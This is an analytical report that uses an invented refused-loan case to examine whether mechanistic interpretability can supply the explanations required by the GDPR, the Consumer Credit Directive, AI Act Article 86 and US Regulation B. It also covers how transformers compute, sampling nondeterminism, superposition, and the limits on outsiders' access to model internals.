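# Why mechanistic interpretability cannot yet supply the explanations the law requires for decisions by frontier AI models

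## A refused loan and the terms needed to discuss it

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a trained neural network turns its input into its output by examining and altering the numbers inside the network. Much of the work is motivated by concern about AI safety, but it may also have a use in law. Several legal systems entitle a person refused credit, work or a benefit to an explanation of the decision, and a large language model can make such a decision without anyone, including its maker, knowing in detail how it did so. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that for some applications the inability to see inside the models is "literally a legal blocker to their adoption". He gave the example of mortgage assessment, where the law requires decisions to be explainable.

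Amodei assumes that seeing inside the model would satisfy the law, but he cites no statute and does not say what an adequate explanation would contain. He also has a commercial interest in the assumption, since he announces in the same essay that Anthropic will try to sell interpretability to industries that especially value explanations. He may still be right, and the following sections test his assumption on a single refused loan.

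### Ms A.'s application

Ms A., her lender and all the figures about her are invented. She asks for a loan of 12,000 euros. Her debt repayments are 1,050 euros a month, or 42% of her net monthly income of 2,500 euros. The lender's written guideline is 40%, or 1,000 euros for her, so she exceeds it by 50 euros a month. Her file also includes a seven-month gap in employment for maternity leave.

The lender combines the guideline and the file into one text, the prompt, and sends it to a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at the time. The model runs on the servers of the developer, the company that trained it. The lender reaches it through an API, an interface through which one firm's software sends requests to another's, and gets back only text, in this case "refuse". This report calls Ms A. the affected person and the lender the deployer, the organisation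 that uses the model to decide and owes her the explanation. The document she eventually receives is the statement of reasons.

Before writing it, the lender runs the same file 100 times. The model refuses 62 times and approves 38 times.

Researchers have already tested language models on this kind of work. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) tested them on underwriting decisions for 1,500 pairs of synthetic mortgage applications. The applications in each pair were alike in income, credit score and other risk factors but carried names associated with different races. *MortarBench* (2026) tested seven models three times on questions from mortgage origination and found error rates from 22% to 68%. Neither study shows that lenders use language models to decide real applications.

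### From the file to an answer

Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, fragments of text that are often a word or part of a word. "Leave" is probably one token and "1,050" may be several. Each token becomes a list of numbers, thousands of them in a large model, and the model passes these lists through a stack of layers. Nearly all current language models share this design, the transformer. Each layer has two kinds of component. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the list at each position separately. Both add their result to what is already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step for layer ℓ as follows, leaving out some rescaling:

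h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

The list h is an activation, which means the numbers that the model computes at one layer and one position while it processes a particular input. The weights are the numbers, fixed in training, that determine what attention and the MLP do. The model uses the same weights for every applicant, but the activations it computes for Ms A. depend on the text of her file.

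The model might have followed a sensible procedure, in which attention carries the 40% from the guideline to the place where her repayments appear, an MLP detects that 42 is more than 40, and later layers turn that into a refusal. This is a guess, because no programmer wrote such a comparison into the model. Amodei contrasts generative AI with ordinary software in this respect. A conventional program does something because a person programmed it to, whereas training produces mechanisms that nobody designed. The model might compare the two percentages, respond to the word "gap", or do both.

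After the last layer, the model has a score for every token that could come next, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose for simplicity that the verdict is a single token, with a probability of 0.62 for "refuse" and 0.38 for "approve". The two scores then differ by ln(0.62/0.38), about 0.49. The software chooses between the two tokens at random, using the probabilities as weights. A setting called temperature controls this draw, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains, and at a temperature of zero the software should always choose the most probable token. Ms A. would then get 100 refusals out of 100, but the computation behind them would be the same and no easier to explain.

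### Why one file gets two answers

A lender often cannot set the temperature to zero. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, sent identical requests to fourteen commercial deployments of language models, and eight rejected that setting. The models had to label whether documents met a regulatory requirement, and Suzuki sent each of 70 prompts five times on each of two days. Twelve of the fourteen deployments changed their label on at least one prompt. On a single day, GPT-6 Astra, through OpenAI's own API, changed its label on 6 of the 70 prompts. Claude Opus 5.5, through Anthropic's, changed its label on 11 and the passages it cited as evidence on 23.

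These were medical-device documents, and Suzuki works for the company that built the deterministic alternative that the paper compares with the models. Judging by the results, Ms A.'s case also seems unusually close. Two runs of her file disagree 47% of the time (2 × 0.62 × 0.38), compared with averages of about 5% for GPT-6 Astra and 8% for Opus 5.5 over Suzuki's prompts. But those averages include close cases, such as a prompt on which Opus 5.5 answered "Satisfied" once, "Not satisfied" once and "Cannot determine" three times.

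Random draws are only part of the reason. A server usually processes several customers' requests together in a batch. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), drawing on work at Thinking Machines Lab, explains that the size of the batch can change how the hardware groups its additions. Computers round as they add, so a different grouping gives slightly different scores. Suzuki tested this on a model he ran himself. With software that removes the dependence on the batch, all 350 outputs matched the reference outputs byte for byte. Without it, the label changed on 5 of 70 prompts. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), such differences have little effect on a token whose probability is close to 0 or 1, but a considerable effect when the probability is between 0.2 and 0.8, where Ms A.'s verdict lies.

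The 62 is itself an estimate. With 100 runs, the underlying refusal rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 71%.

### Why one neuron serves many concepts

Most of the individual units of a network, its neurons, do not stand for one thing. Even a lender that could look at the activations could therefore not expect to find one number that stands for maternity leave and check whether it was high. Amodei recalls that when he and his colleagues began studying language models, they found a few neurons with a clear meaning, but the vast majority mixed many unrelated words and concepts. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

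The leading explanation for this is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in the space of activations rather than its own neuron. A feature is a direction that researchers take to represent a concept. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) illustrates superposition with five features in two dimensions. If the features are evenly spread, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. Suppose "high debt" points along the first neuron and its neighbour is "employment gap". A file with high debt and no gap sets that neuron to 1, but a file with a gap and no debt still sets it to 0.31, the cosine of 72 degrees. Someone who sees only the 0.31 cannot tell whether the applicant has a little debt or a long employment gap.

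Reading along the feature's direction instead of along a neuron does not remove the problem. If xᵢ is the true strength of feature i and wᵢ its direction, with length 1, then the reading is

xᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) xⱼ, summed over all other features j.

The second term is interference. It vanishes if all the directions are at right angles, which is impossible once there are more features than dimensions. Zhao argues that a network can tolerate interference because features are sparse. Few texts mention both maternity leave and the rules of chess, so the directions for these two features can overlap with little effect. Interference is worse between features that often occur together, as debt and employment gaps plausibly do in loan files. In a model with thousands of dimensions, the overlaps can be far smaller than 0.31, but there are also far more features to overlap.

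Superposition remains a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues point to work showing that neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough for each feature to have its own, so polysemantic neurons do not prove it. Either way, the neurons are unlabelled, and the lender cannot tell by reading them one at a time whether the leave counted against Ms A.

### What makes an explanation mechanistic

Barez and colleagues set two criteria for mechanistic interpretability. The analysis must examine the model's internals, and it must support causal claims through interventions, which means deliberately changing an internal activation and observing the effect on the output. Finding that a feature for maternity leave is active when the model processes Ms A.'s file meets only the first criterion, because the model may represent the leave without using it. Suppressing the feature and observing that the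 refusal rate falls would also meet the second.

The word "mechanistic" is often used more loosely than this. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) lists four senses, from a narrow one that requires a causal claim to a broad one that covers all interpretability research. Ms A. needs the narrow sense, because she wants to know what made the difference. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) gives a stricter definition, under which explanations must trace a causal process, refer to real entities within the model, make predictions that could fail, and be "model-level". *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) clarifies that a model-level explanation covers the neural network and not the sampling method around it. A perfect explanation of this kind would therefore account for the 0.62, but not for why the run that counted produced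 "refuse" rather than "approve", since that depended on the random draw.

Two other approaches are often called explainable AI. One of them, input scoring, gives each part of the input a number for its influence on the output. SHAP, one of the best-known scoring methods, estimates how the output changes as inputs are removed and restored in many combinations, then scores each input by its average effect. For Ms A.'s file, it might give the repayments a high score and the employment gap a lower one. It would not show whether the model had treated the gap as lost income or as a sign that the applicant is a mother, a difference that could matter a great deal in law. Barez and colleagues add that different scoring methods can give substantially different accounts of the same prediction.

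The other approach is to build a model that people can read from the start. The simplest example is a points table for credit. A concept bottleneck model is more elaborate. It first estimates a fixed set of named concepts, such as debt burden or stability of income, and then decides from those alone. It is less accurate if the set leaves out something relevant. Newer versions recover the accuracy by also using information outside the named concepts, but nobody can interpret that extra part. A lender could choose such a model for its next applicant, but that would not explain what the frontier model did with Ms A.'s file.

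### Three meanings of "explanation"

Amodei's sentence implies that seeing inside a model lets us explain its decisions. Whether it does depends on what "explanation" means. The word has at least three meanings, and in Ms A.'s case an explanation in one sense may not be an explanation in another.

It can mean a cause: what made the output come out as it did. This is what mechanistic interpretability looks for.

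An explanation can also mean a justification, an account of why the decision was right. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) relays a distinction in which an explanation shows how the system arrived at its prediction and a justification shows why anyone should believe the prediction is correct. In law a justification goes further. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) describes it as showing that the decision is right and just, and notes that giving a reason normally means invoking a rule broader than the case at hand. The lender has such a rule. The guideline is 40% and Ms A. is at 42%, so the refusal follows. But she was at 42% in all 100 runs, and 38 of them ended in approval, so the guideline may justify the refusal without being what produced it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* makes a related distinction for human agents, between normative reasons,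 which favour an action, and motivating reasons, which the agent takes to favour it and acts on.

Finally, an explanation can be a message to someone, which succeeds if that person understands it and can use it. *XAI-P-T* (2020), a review of the field, describes this as the social side of explanation, in which the explainer passes knowledge to the person asking. A complete list of causes makes a poor message. People usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another, and *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) reports that this narrower question is simpler to answer and that the answers are easier to understand. Ms A. would ask why she was refused rather than approved, and she could act on the answer "Your repayments are 50 euros a month above our limit."

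The message may also be bad advice. If the model was reacting to the employment gap, she could pay off part of her debt, apply again at 39% and be no more likely to get the loan. She can safely act on the message only if it names the actual cause of the refusal. The lender also needs a reason the law accepts in order to defend the message. Examining the model's internals would give direct evidence only about the cause. How much else the lender must give her depends on the wording of the law.

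## What the law requires an explanation to contain

Three European Union laws bear on the refusal of Ms A.'s euro loan: the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Consumer Credit Directive and the AI Act. The GDPR, which governs the handling of personal data, matters most for now because the EU's highest court has ruled, in a case much like hers, on what it requires.

Scholars long disagreed about whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) traces the dispute. The words "explanation of the decision reached" appear only in recital 71, which is in the non-binding preamble. The binding articles grant "meaningful information about the logic involved" in solely automated decisions, along with rights to human intervention, to express a view and to contest the decision. Some scholars held that the information articles cover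 only a system's general logic. Selbst and Powles replied in 2017 that the rights together required an explanation in practice. In February 2025 the court largely agreed with them.

### A phone contract at ten euros a month

An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a contract that would have cost her 10 euros a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the firm to explain the logic of its assessment. The firm went to court, claiming trade secrecy, and lost in 2019. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but the judges found that she could not understand from this how the firm had arrived at her score.

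The judgment became final, but CK received nothing more. The city of Vienna refused to enforce it, saying the firm had already disclosed enough. CK sued again, and the Vienna administrative court asked an expert what the firm should hand over. The expert listed CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert said CK should also get a list of scores from the surrounding twelve months, so that she could check the firm's account.

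She had good reason to check it, because the score the firm disclosed to her showed very good credit standing, but the assessment behind the refusal had apparently rated her unable to afford 10 euros a month. The Vienna court therefore asked the EU's judges how much a firm must tell a person before the information counts as "meaningful".

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR gives a person in CK's position "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism of the automated decision and its result. The firm must explain concisely and intelligibly the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The main purpose is to let her contest the decision, which she cannot do properly without understanding the reasons for it. The Court also compared translations of "meaningful", which emphasise usefulness in Dutch, relevance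 in Romanian and importance in Spanish, and treated these senses as complementary.

In paragraph 62, the Court suggests that a national court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. For Ms A., the explanation might be "With repayments of 1,000 euros a month, you would have got the loan." The lender could look for such an explanation by running the model again with one fact in the input changed and comparing the results (a counterfactual test). But the Court says only that a judge may accept this kind of explanation, which would still have to be true. Since the model approves Ms A.'s unchanged file 38% of the time, the lender could at best tell her that lower repayments would have improved her chances.

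The Court interprets EU law and leaves the national court to decide the dispute, but its interpretation also binds other national courts. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), summarises the duty slightly more broadly than the English text of the judgment. Paragraph 61 requires that the person be able to understand which of her data were used in the decision, and the release adds "and how they have been used". The release is not binding, but a duty to explain the procedure "actually applied" to the data would be hard to meet without some account of how it used them. Within weeks, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade body for financial service providers about people's rights of access in credit scoring.

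### A true account of the wrong procedure

The requirement to explain what was "actually applied" is especially awkward for a lender that uses a language model. CK had received an account of one calculation, but a different one seems to have produced the refusal. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that, if so, the firm must explain how the real result came about, and that CK can also demand the credit profile itself.

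Ms A.'s lender could make the same mistake in good faith. If it tells her that it applied its 40% guideline, it is describing a rule it put in the prompt, but the 38 approvals suggest that the model did not follow that rule strictly. Ms A. might find this out herself. The Court treats a credit profile as personal data even though the firm generated it, so the 100 outputs about her are probably also personal data that she can ask to see.

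National courts had sometimes asked for less. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, reports that an Amsterdam appeal court required only the aggregate weights of the factors, or their importance across all cases, and that Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar position. He also shows that these weights may mislead an applicant, because a model might give income half the weight in general even though credit history decided that applicant's case. The 2025 judgment makes it difficult for courts to accept aggregate weights alone, since it extends the right to the result of the individual decision.

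### Why a complete trace would fail

Under paragraph 59, the lender cannot satisfy the law by disclosing everything, even if the disclosure is accurate. Neither a "complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm" nor a "detailed description of all the steps" is concise and intelligible enough.

One of the main products of mechanistic interpretability is the attribution graph, a diagram for one input that shows which features contributed to which others and to the output. Suppose researchers drew a perfect graph for Ms A.'s file, with every feature correctly labelled and nothing missing. It would describe in detail every step in the model's computation, and a lender that simply sent it to her would not have met its duty. Someone could still use the graph to write a short explanation, or produce it in court as evidence that the explanation is true. But whoever wrote the explanation would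 have to decide what to leave out, because the graph would not determine that.

Even a perfect graph would cover only part of the procedure. The Court's ruling concerns the automated decision as a whole, which includes the lender's guideline, the wording of the prompt and the way the lender turns the model's outputs into a verdict. This last step can greatly change an applicant's chances. If the lender relies on a single run, Ms A. has a 62% chance of refusal. If it runs the file 100 times and follows the majority, and the runs are independent, her chance of refusal is about 99%. The computation inside the network is the same in both cases. An accurate account of the procedure "actually applied" would have to mention the random draw if the lender relied on one.

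Under paragraph 61, the complexity of the operations does not relieve the lender of its duty to explain. The lender therefore needs a short text that accurately describes a very long computation, and the Court does not specify how much that text may omit. A lender that uses a points table can copy out the rules, but a frontier model has no such rules and may weigh seven months of maternity leave differently from one applicant to the next. If it does, the lender may be able to report only a pattern of outputs and not a "principle".

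Górski would avoid the difficulty by changing what counts as an explanation. He argues that technical accounts give applicants nothing they can act on, and that lenders should instead give a justification consisting of the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and an argument connecting them. He points out that we do not expect a judge to disclose which neurons fired while she was deciding. His proposal is consistent with paragraph 59, and Ms A.'s lender could already carry it out, since it has a written guideline and her figures. The proposal is harder to reconcile with the words "actually applied", because a justification, like the account CK received, need not match how the decision was made.

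### When an output counts as a decision

CK's right depends on Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. An earlier ruling of the same court makes it risky for a lender to try to avoid the article by having an employee sign each refusal. In that case, SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scored the probability that a person would meet her payment obligations, and a bank used the score to decide on a loan. The agency could say that it had only supplied a number and the bank had made the decision.

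The Court disagreed in December 2023. *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)*, a commentary on the judgment, explains that Article 22 applies when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects on the person. The score met all three conditions because the bank relied heavily on it and refused almost every applicant whose score was insufficient. Calculating the score was therefore already a decision under Article 22, so the explanation has to come from the firm that knows how the score arose.

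If the lender's employee confirms nearly every "refuse" the model returns, Ms A. could argue from the SCHUFA judgment that the model's output was the decision. The analogy is imperfect, since SCHUFA was a separate company and the employee works for the lender. If the employee reopened the files and regularly overruled the model, Article 22 would not apply.

The SCHUFA judgment does not obviously shift the duty to the frontier model's developer, either. The agency had its own data on the loan applicant and its own scoring method. Ms A.'s lender supplied the file, the guideline and the question, and the developer's servers returned an answer. The lender arranged this for its own purposes, so it remains the natural party to explain the result, even though it knows far less about the computation than SCHUFA knew about its score.

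### The Consumer Credit Directive

The European Union's new Consumer Credit Directive, *Directive 2023/2225* (2023), removes most of the argument about whether a decision was "solely" automated. Its Article 18(8) covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, even if an employee signs off on the result. According to Mondaq's *Consumer Credit Directive II*, the applicant can demand human intervention, a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, a chance to give her view and a review of the decision. The explanation must include the logic and risks of the automated processing, as well as its significance and effects on the decision. National rules under the directive must apply from 20 November 2026.

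Górski thinks this wording is still vague. "Logic" might mean the bare fact that the lender used an AI system, the kinds of data it fed in, the general influence of each kind, their influence in one case, or a full set of formulas. He treats the GDPR as a guide to the directive because their wording is so similar. If he is right, the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment excludes the first and last of these meanings, because the bare fact that the lender used AI does not explain any procedure and a full set of formulas would not satisfy paragraph 59.

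The directive also limits what the lender may consider. Article 18(3) requires it to assess creditworthiness using relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. An accurate explanation could therefore reveal a breach. If the lender had to write "The model counted your maternity leave against you", Ms A. would have grounds for a complaint.

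### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even when a decision is not solely automated. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III, which includes systems that assess creditworthiness, sort job applicants or determine access to public benefits. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she must consider those effects harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in reaching the decision and of the decision's "main elements".

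The developer owes Ms A. nothing under this article. The Act defines a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, which here means the lender. The lender may also be a "provider" under the amended Act, which is marked up in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). That term includes a company that develops an AI system and puts it into service for its own use under its own name, which may describe a lender that builds a loan-assessment tool around someone else's model.

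Article 86 also requires less information about the AI system than the phrase "right to explanation" might suggest. The system's "role" is its place in the procedure, for example whether the lender treated an output of "refuse" as final or as advice. The "main elements" are those of the decision, and the wording does not require an account of activations or features. But if the lender lets the model decide, the main elements of the decision are the factors that led to the model's output, and the lender cannot name them truthfully without evidence of what they were.

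On a plain reading, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, though this is not entirely clear. That was the Act's general application date, and *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, confirms that this year's amendments did not change it. The amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus, did postpone sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the main rules on high-risk systems. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by Cuatrecasas, explains that these rules now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Article 86 appears to be unaffected because it is in Chapter IX.

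Article 86 seems to apply even while part of Chapter III is postponed until December 2027. It refers directly to the Annex III list, and legislators who wanted to postpone it could have named it. The reasons for the postponement in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also support this reading. They include delays to the technical standards that providers need in order to comply, and a deployer does not need a technical standard to tell someone why it refused her. A lender could object that Article 86 covers only "high-risk" systems, and that Article 6, which makes a system high-risk, is in the postponed part of Chapter III. No Annex III system would then be high-risk in law until December 2027, and Article 86 would have nothing to apply to. A court could agree with the lender, since the reading given here is an inference from the structure of the Act.

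If Article 86 does apply, deployers would owe explanations now but have no corresponding right to help from providers for sixteen months. The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to give deployers the information they need to interpret its output, but that duty is among those postponed.

The date may matter little for loans. Under Article 86(3), the right exists only to the extent that EU law does not otherwise provide for it. Górski concludes that Article 86 does not apply to credit scoring at all, because the Consumer Credit Directive already provides the right. But the words "to the extent" might allow Article 86 to apply in some credit cases, for instance where the directive's explanation would not cover the AI system's role in the procedure. Article 86 could matter more to an applicant whom an employer or a benefits office turned down on a model's recommendation. The Consumer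 Credit Directive would not help that applicant, and neither would Article 22 of the GDPR if a person really made the final decision.

### The American list of reasons

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, as amended in 1976, requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant its reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Such a refusal is an "adverse action", and Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to give an adverse action notice within 30 days of receiving a completed application. The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. A lender may not simply write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a passing score.

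The official commentary on Regulation B states that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. But the reasons must describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender must not leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant will not see how it relates to creditworthiness.

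The commentary also suggests how to find the principal reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. The lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, and reports the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below that average. Suppose those applicants average 40 points for debt burden, 30 for employment history and 25 for savings, and Ms A. scores 22, 24 and 26. She is 18 points below on debt burden and 6 below on employment history, so these are the principal reasons in her case, in that order.

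This method needs a separate score for each factor, and a language model that returns only "refuse" doesn't provide those scores. Regulation B calls any method of evaluation that is not a statistically sound scoring system "judgmental", and a prompted language model probably belongs in this category. For judgmental systems, the commentary requires reasons that relate to the factors "actually reviewed by the person making the decision". Its drafters assumed that a person makes the decision and can be asked about it. If a model makes the decision instead, the lender has to find another way to establish which facts in the file determined the outcome.

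The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took the position in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that a lender must give specific reasons even if its algorithm is too complex for it to identify them. In a second circular, 2023-03, the CFPB (2023) said that lenders may not tick a reason on the official sample form if it does not accurately describe why they refused credit. The agency withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its list *Withdrawn Guidance*. The statute, Regulation B and the commentary on accurate reasons do not depend on the circulars, so the text of the law still counts against an American lender that pleads complexity, but there is no longer an explicit statement from the regulator. In the EU, paragraph 61 of the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment is binding authority that complexity is no excuse.

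Other jurisdictions are still changing their rules. California's privacy regulator has adopted rules that let people ask a business about the logic of an automated tool and its role in a significant decision. Businesses must comply from January 2027. Colorado's 2024 AI act included a duty to state the principal reasons for an adverse decision. In 2025, amid attempts to rewrite the act, the legislature postponed its start to the end of June 2026, so a lender there needs to check the current text. The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces the British version of Article 22 with rules that permit more automated decisions, provided that people receive information about them and can contest them before a human.

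### Six conditions for a statement of reasons

The following list is this report's own summary of what the EU and US sources require, and no statute contains it. Later sections use it to judge what each method could contribute to Ms A.'s statement of reasons.

1. It must be about this case. A description of how the model treats applicants in general does not explain why Ms A. was unsuccessful.
2. It must be true of the process used. This follows from "actually applied" in the EU and from "actually considered or scored" in the US commentary. A sensible reason that played no part in the refusal fails.
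3. It must name the main factors and data. EU law refers to the "main elements" of the decision and to the personal data that went into it, and US law to the principal reasons.
4. The affected person must be able to understand it. A formula, a table of weights or an attribution graph fails here, however accurate it is.
5. It must be sufficient for her to contest the decision. Edwards and Veale made the point in 2017, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes: even an accurate account of what drove a decision means little to someone who has no way of using it to challenge the result or put an error right.
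6. Whoever owes it must be able to deliver it on time. Regulation B allows 30 days, and the GDPR normally allows one month from the request. Article 86 sets no deadline. An analysis that only the developer could perform, or that takes a research team half a year, does not help a lender with a letter to send.

These conditions can conflict. Adding detail may make the statement truer but harder to understand, and a shorter statement may leave Ms A. too little to contest. Mechanistic interpretability bears most directly on whether the statement is true of the process used, because it provides evidence about what happened inside the model. It does not make the statement readable, and it cannot by itself give a lender access to someone else's model.

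EU and US law agree most closely on accuracy and differ most on what the applicant can do with the explanation. The GDPR ties the explanation to a right to contest the decision before a human. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives a refused applicant no such general right, although an accurate notice may show her an error in her file or help her to suspect discrimination. The GDPR therefore requires more detail. An American lender could send Ms A. only the phrase "excessive obligations in relation to income", which appears on Regulation B's sample form, if that were the only principal reason. The same phrase from a European lender would tell her which of her data mattered, but not how much or that 50 euros a month separated her from the limit. Neither lender could lawfully send it if the model had refused her because of the employment gap.

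## Who can open the model: weights, secrecy and records

Ms A.'s lender must explain the refusal to her but cannot run any method that needs the model's activations. The weights stay on the developer's servers, and the activations computed from her file are normally discarded once the model has answered. The developer could examine the refusal, but it has no duty to explain it to her.

### Levels of access

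Outside auditors have the same problem, and most of the research on access is about them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three main levels of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as token probabilities. White-box access is unrestricted and includes the weights, the activations and the ability to train the model further.

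The lender has black-box access, so it can run Ms A.'s file 100 times, change one fact and run it again. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an audit needs at least this much access, and that the results are bound to be faithful to how the system behaves in practice. Casper and colleagues are more sceptical, pointing out that many counterfactual explanations built from outputs alone are misleading because they do not reliably identify what caused the output, and that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its internal reasoning is biased. Both papers can be right, because outputs are good evidence of what the model does with the files the lender tries but weaker evidence of why it does it.

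Token probabilities would save the lender some work. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators who have these probabilities can estimate a model's behaviour directly instead of sampling it many times. If the verdict is the first token the model writes, the lender could read the 0.62 from a single call. If the model writes out its reasoning first, that reasoning may almost completely determine the verdict. The final "refuse" could then have a probability of 0.99, which would not show the lender that other runs end in approval. Developers have a reason to withhold token probabilities, because outsiders can use them to work out details of a model's architecture.

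Both papers count a limited view of activations as grey-box access, but a table in the paper by Casper and colleagues marks mechanistic interpretability as impossible at that level. The likely reason is that grey-box users cannot carry out the interventions that a causal claim needs. Charnock and colleagues write that these users can observe how the model transforms an input, while white-box users can "view and change" its internal states.

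Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which an outsider can run any analysis on the developer's machines but cannot copy the model. Their table lists mechanistic interpretability as possible at this level too. A developer could therefore let someone else investigate the refusal while keeping its weights secret.

Few developers let outsiders examine a model's internals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that developers decide whether outsiders get access to frontier systems, that this access often stops at the API, and that access to model internals is "highly limited". Charnock and colleagues want auditors to get more access, but they suggest white-box access mainly for models whose capabilities have jumped or whose release depends on the evaluation, and a dispute over a refused loan would not meet either condition.

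### Trade secrets in court

If Ms A. goes to court, someone will probably plead trade secrecy. EU law protects secret information if it has commercial value because it is secret and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The weights of a closed frontier model easily fit that definition.

In CK's case, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that secrecy does not automatically defeat the right to an explanation. A firm that believes the explanation contains trade secrets must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the person may see. The Court also rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret of the firm or a third party. This matters to Ms A. because the secrets in her case belong mainly to a third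 party, the developer.

Antunes (2025), in *Balancing access and trade secrets in automated credit-scoring*, expects authorities and courts to order summaries or redacted documents, and says the duty to explain does not extend to source code, proprietary formulas or model files. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* predicts more work for the authorities and further questions about when and how firms should consult them.

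The ruling may not help Ms A. get the model opened. It concerns information that the lender would have to give her if it were not secret. The lender never owed her the weights, because the Court held that an algorithm is not an intelligible explanation. A judge might still want the weights to check that the lender's short explanation is true. The Vienna court had a similar concern about CK's explanation, but the Court's judgment does not clearly oblige a firm to supply material just so that its explanation can be checked.

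Ms A.'s lender also cannot produce the model, because it has only an account with a supplier, whereas Dun & Bradstreet had its own formula. A court could find that the lender had failed to explain its decision, and blaming the supplier would probably not excuse the lender, since it chose a model it could not inspect.

The GDPR provides two ways to get information or help from the developer. When a developer runs a model for a business customer, it is normally a "processor", meaning a company that handles personal data on another's behalf. Under Article 58, a data protection authority can demand all the information it needs for its tasks from the processor as well as from the lender. Article 28 requires the lender's contract with the processor to commit the processor to helping answer people's requests, "insofar as this is possible". It is unclear whether that help includes an interpretability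 study, and the developer could argue that it only has to supply records.

### What a judge could do with the weights

The Vienna court's expert wanted the formula and factor values behind CK's score, which would let someone recalculate it and see what had lowered it. For a frontier model, the formula would be the layer equations, which are largely public, plus billions of weights. None of the weights is labelled "debt" or "employment gap", so the court would still not know which facts about Ms A. mattered, even with the complete calculation.

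An expert would also need hardware that can run the model, the developer's software, and tools fitted to that model, such as sparse autoencoders (SAEs). SAEs rewrite activations as sums of a few features. The developer could more easily hand over the activations the model produced when processing Ms A.'s file, but without the weights the expert could not change them and observe the result.

Sending the court's expert to the developer would be more practical. Casper and colleagues propose secure rooms on the developer's premises and compare them with nuclear inspections, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors. The expert could suppress a feature, record how the refusal rate changed and report the figures without taking the weights away. EU trade-secrets law already lets judges restrict documents and hearings to a few people and publish a redacted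 judgment, although these powers are for disputes about the misuse of secrets. Ms A.'s side would need its own expert to question the findings, and the judge would have to decide whether the feature represented maternity leave.

### What developers must tell deployers

The AI Act requires developers to disclose some information without a court order, but very little of it concerns individual decisions. Since August 2025, Article 53 has required the developer of a general-purpose model to give documentation to companies that build AI systems on the model. The documentation covers the model's architecture and size, the format and maximum length of its inputs, the type and origin of its training data, and the uses the developer permits. The lender could learn from it what the model is suited to, but not why the model refused Ms A.

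Under Article 13, the provider of a high-risk system will have to help deployers interpret its output, though this duty has been postponed. If the lender counts as the provider of its own loan-assessment tool, it will have to write the instructions for itself.

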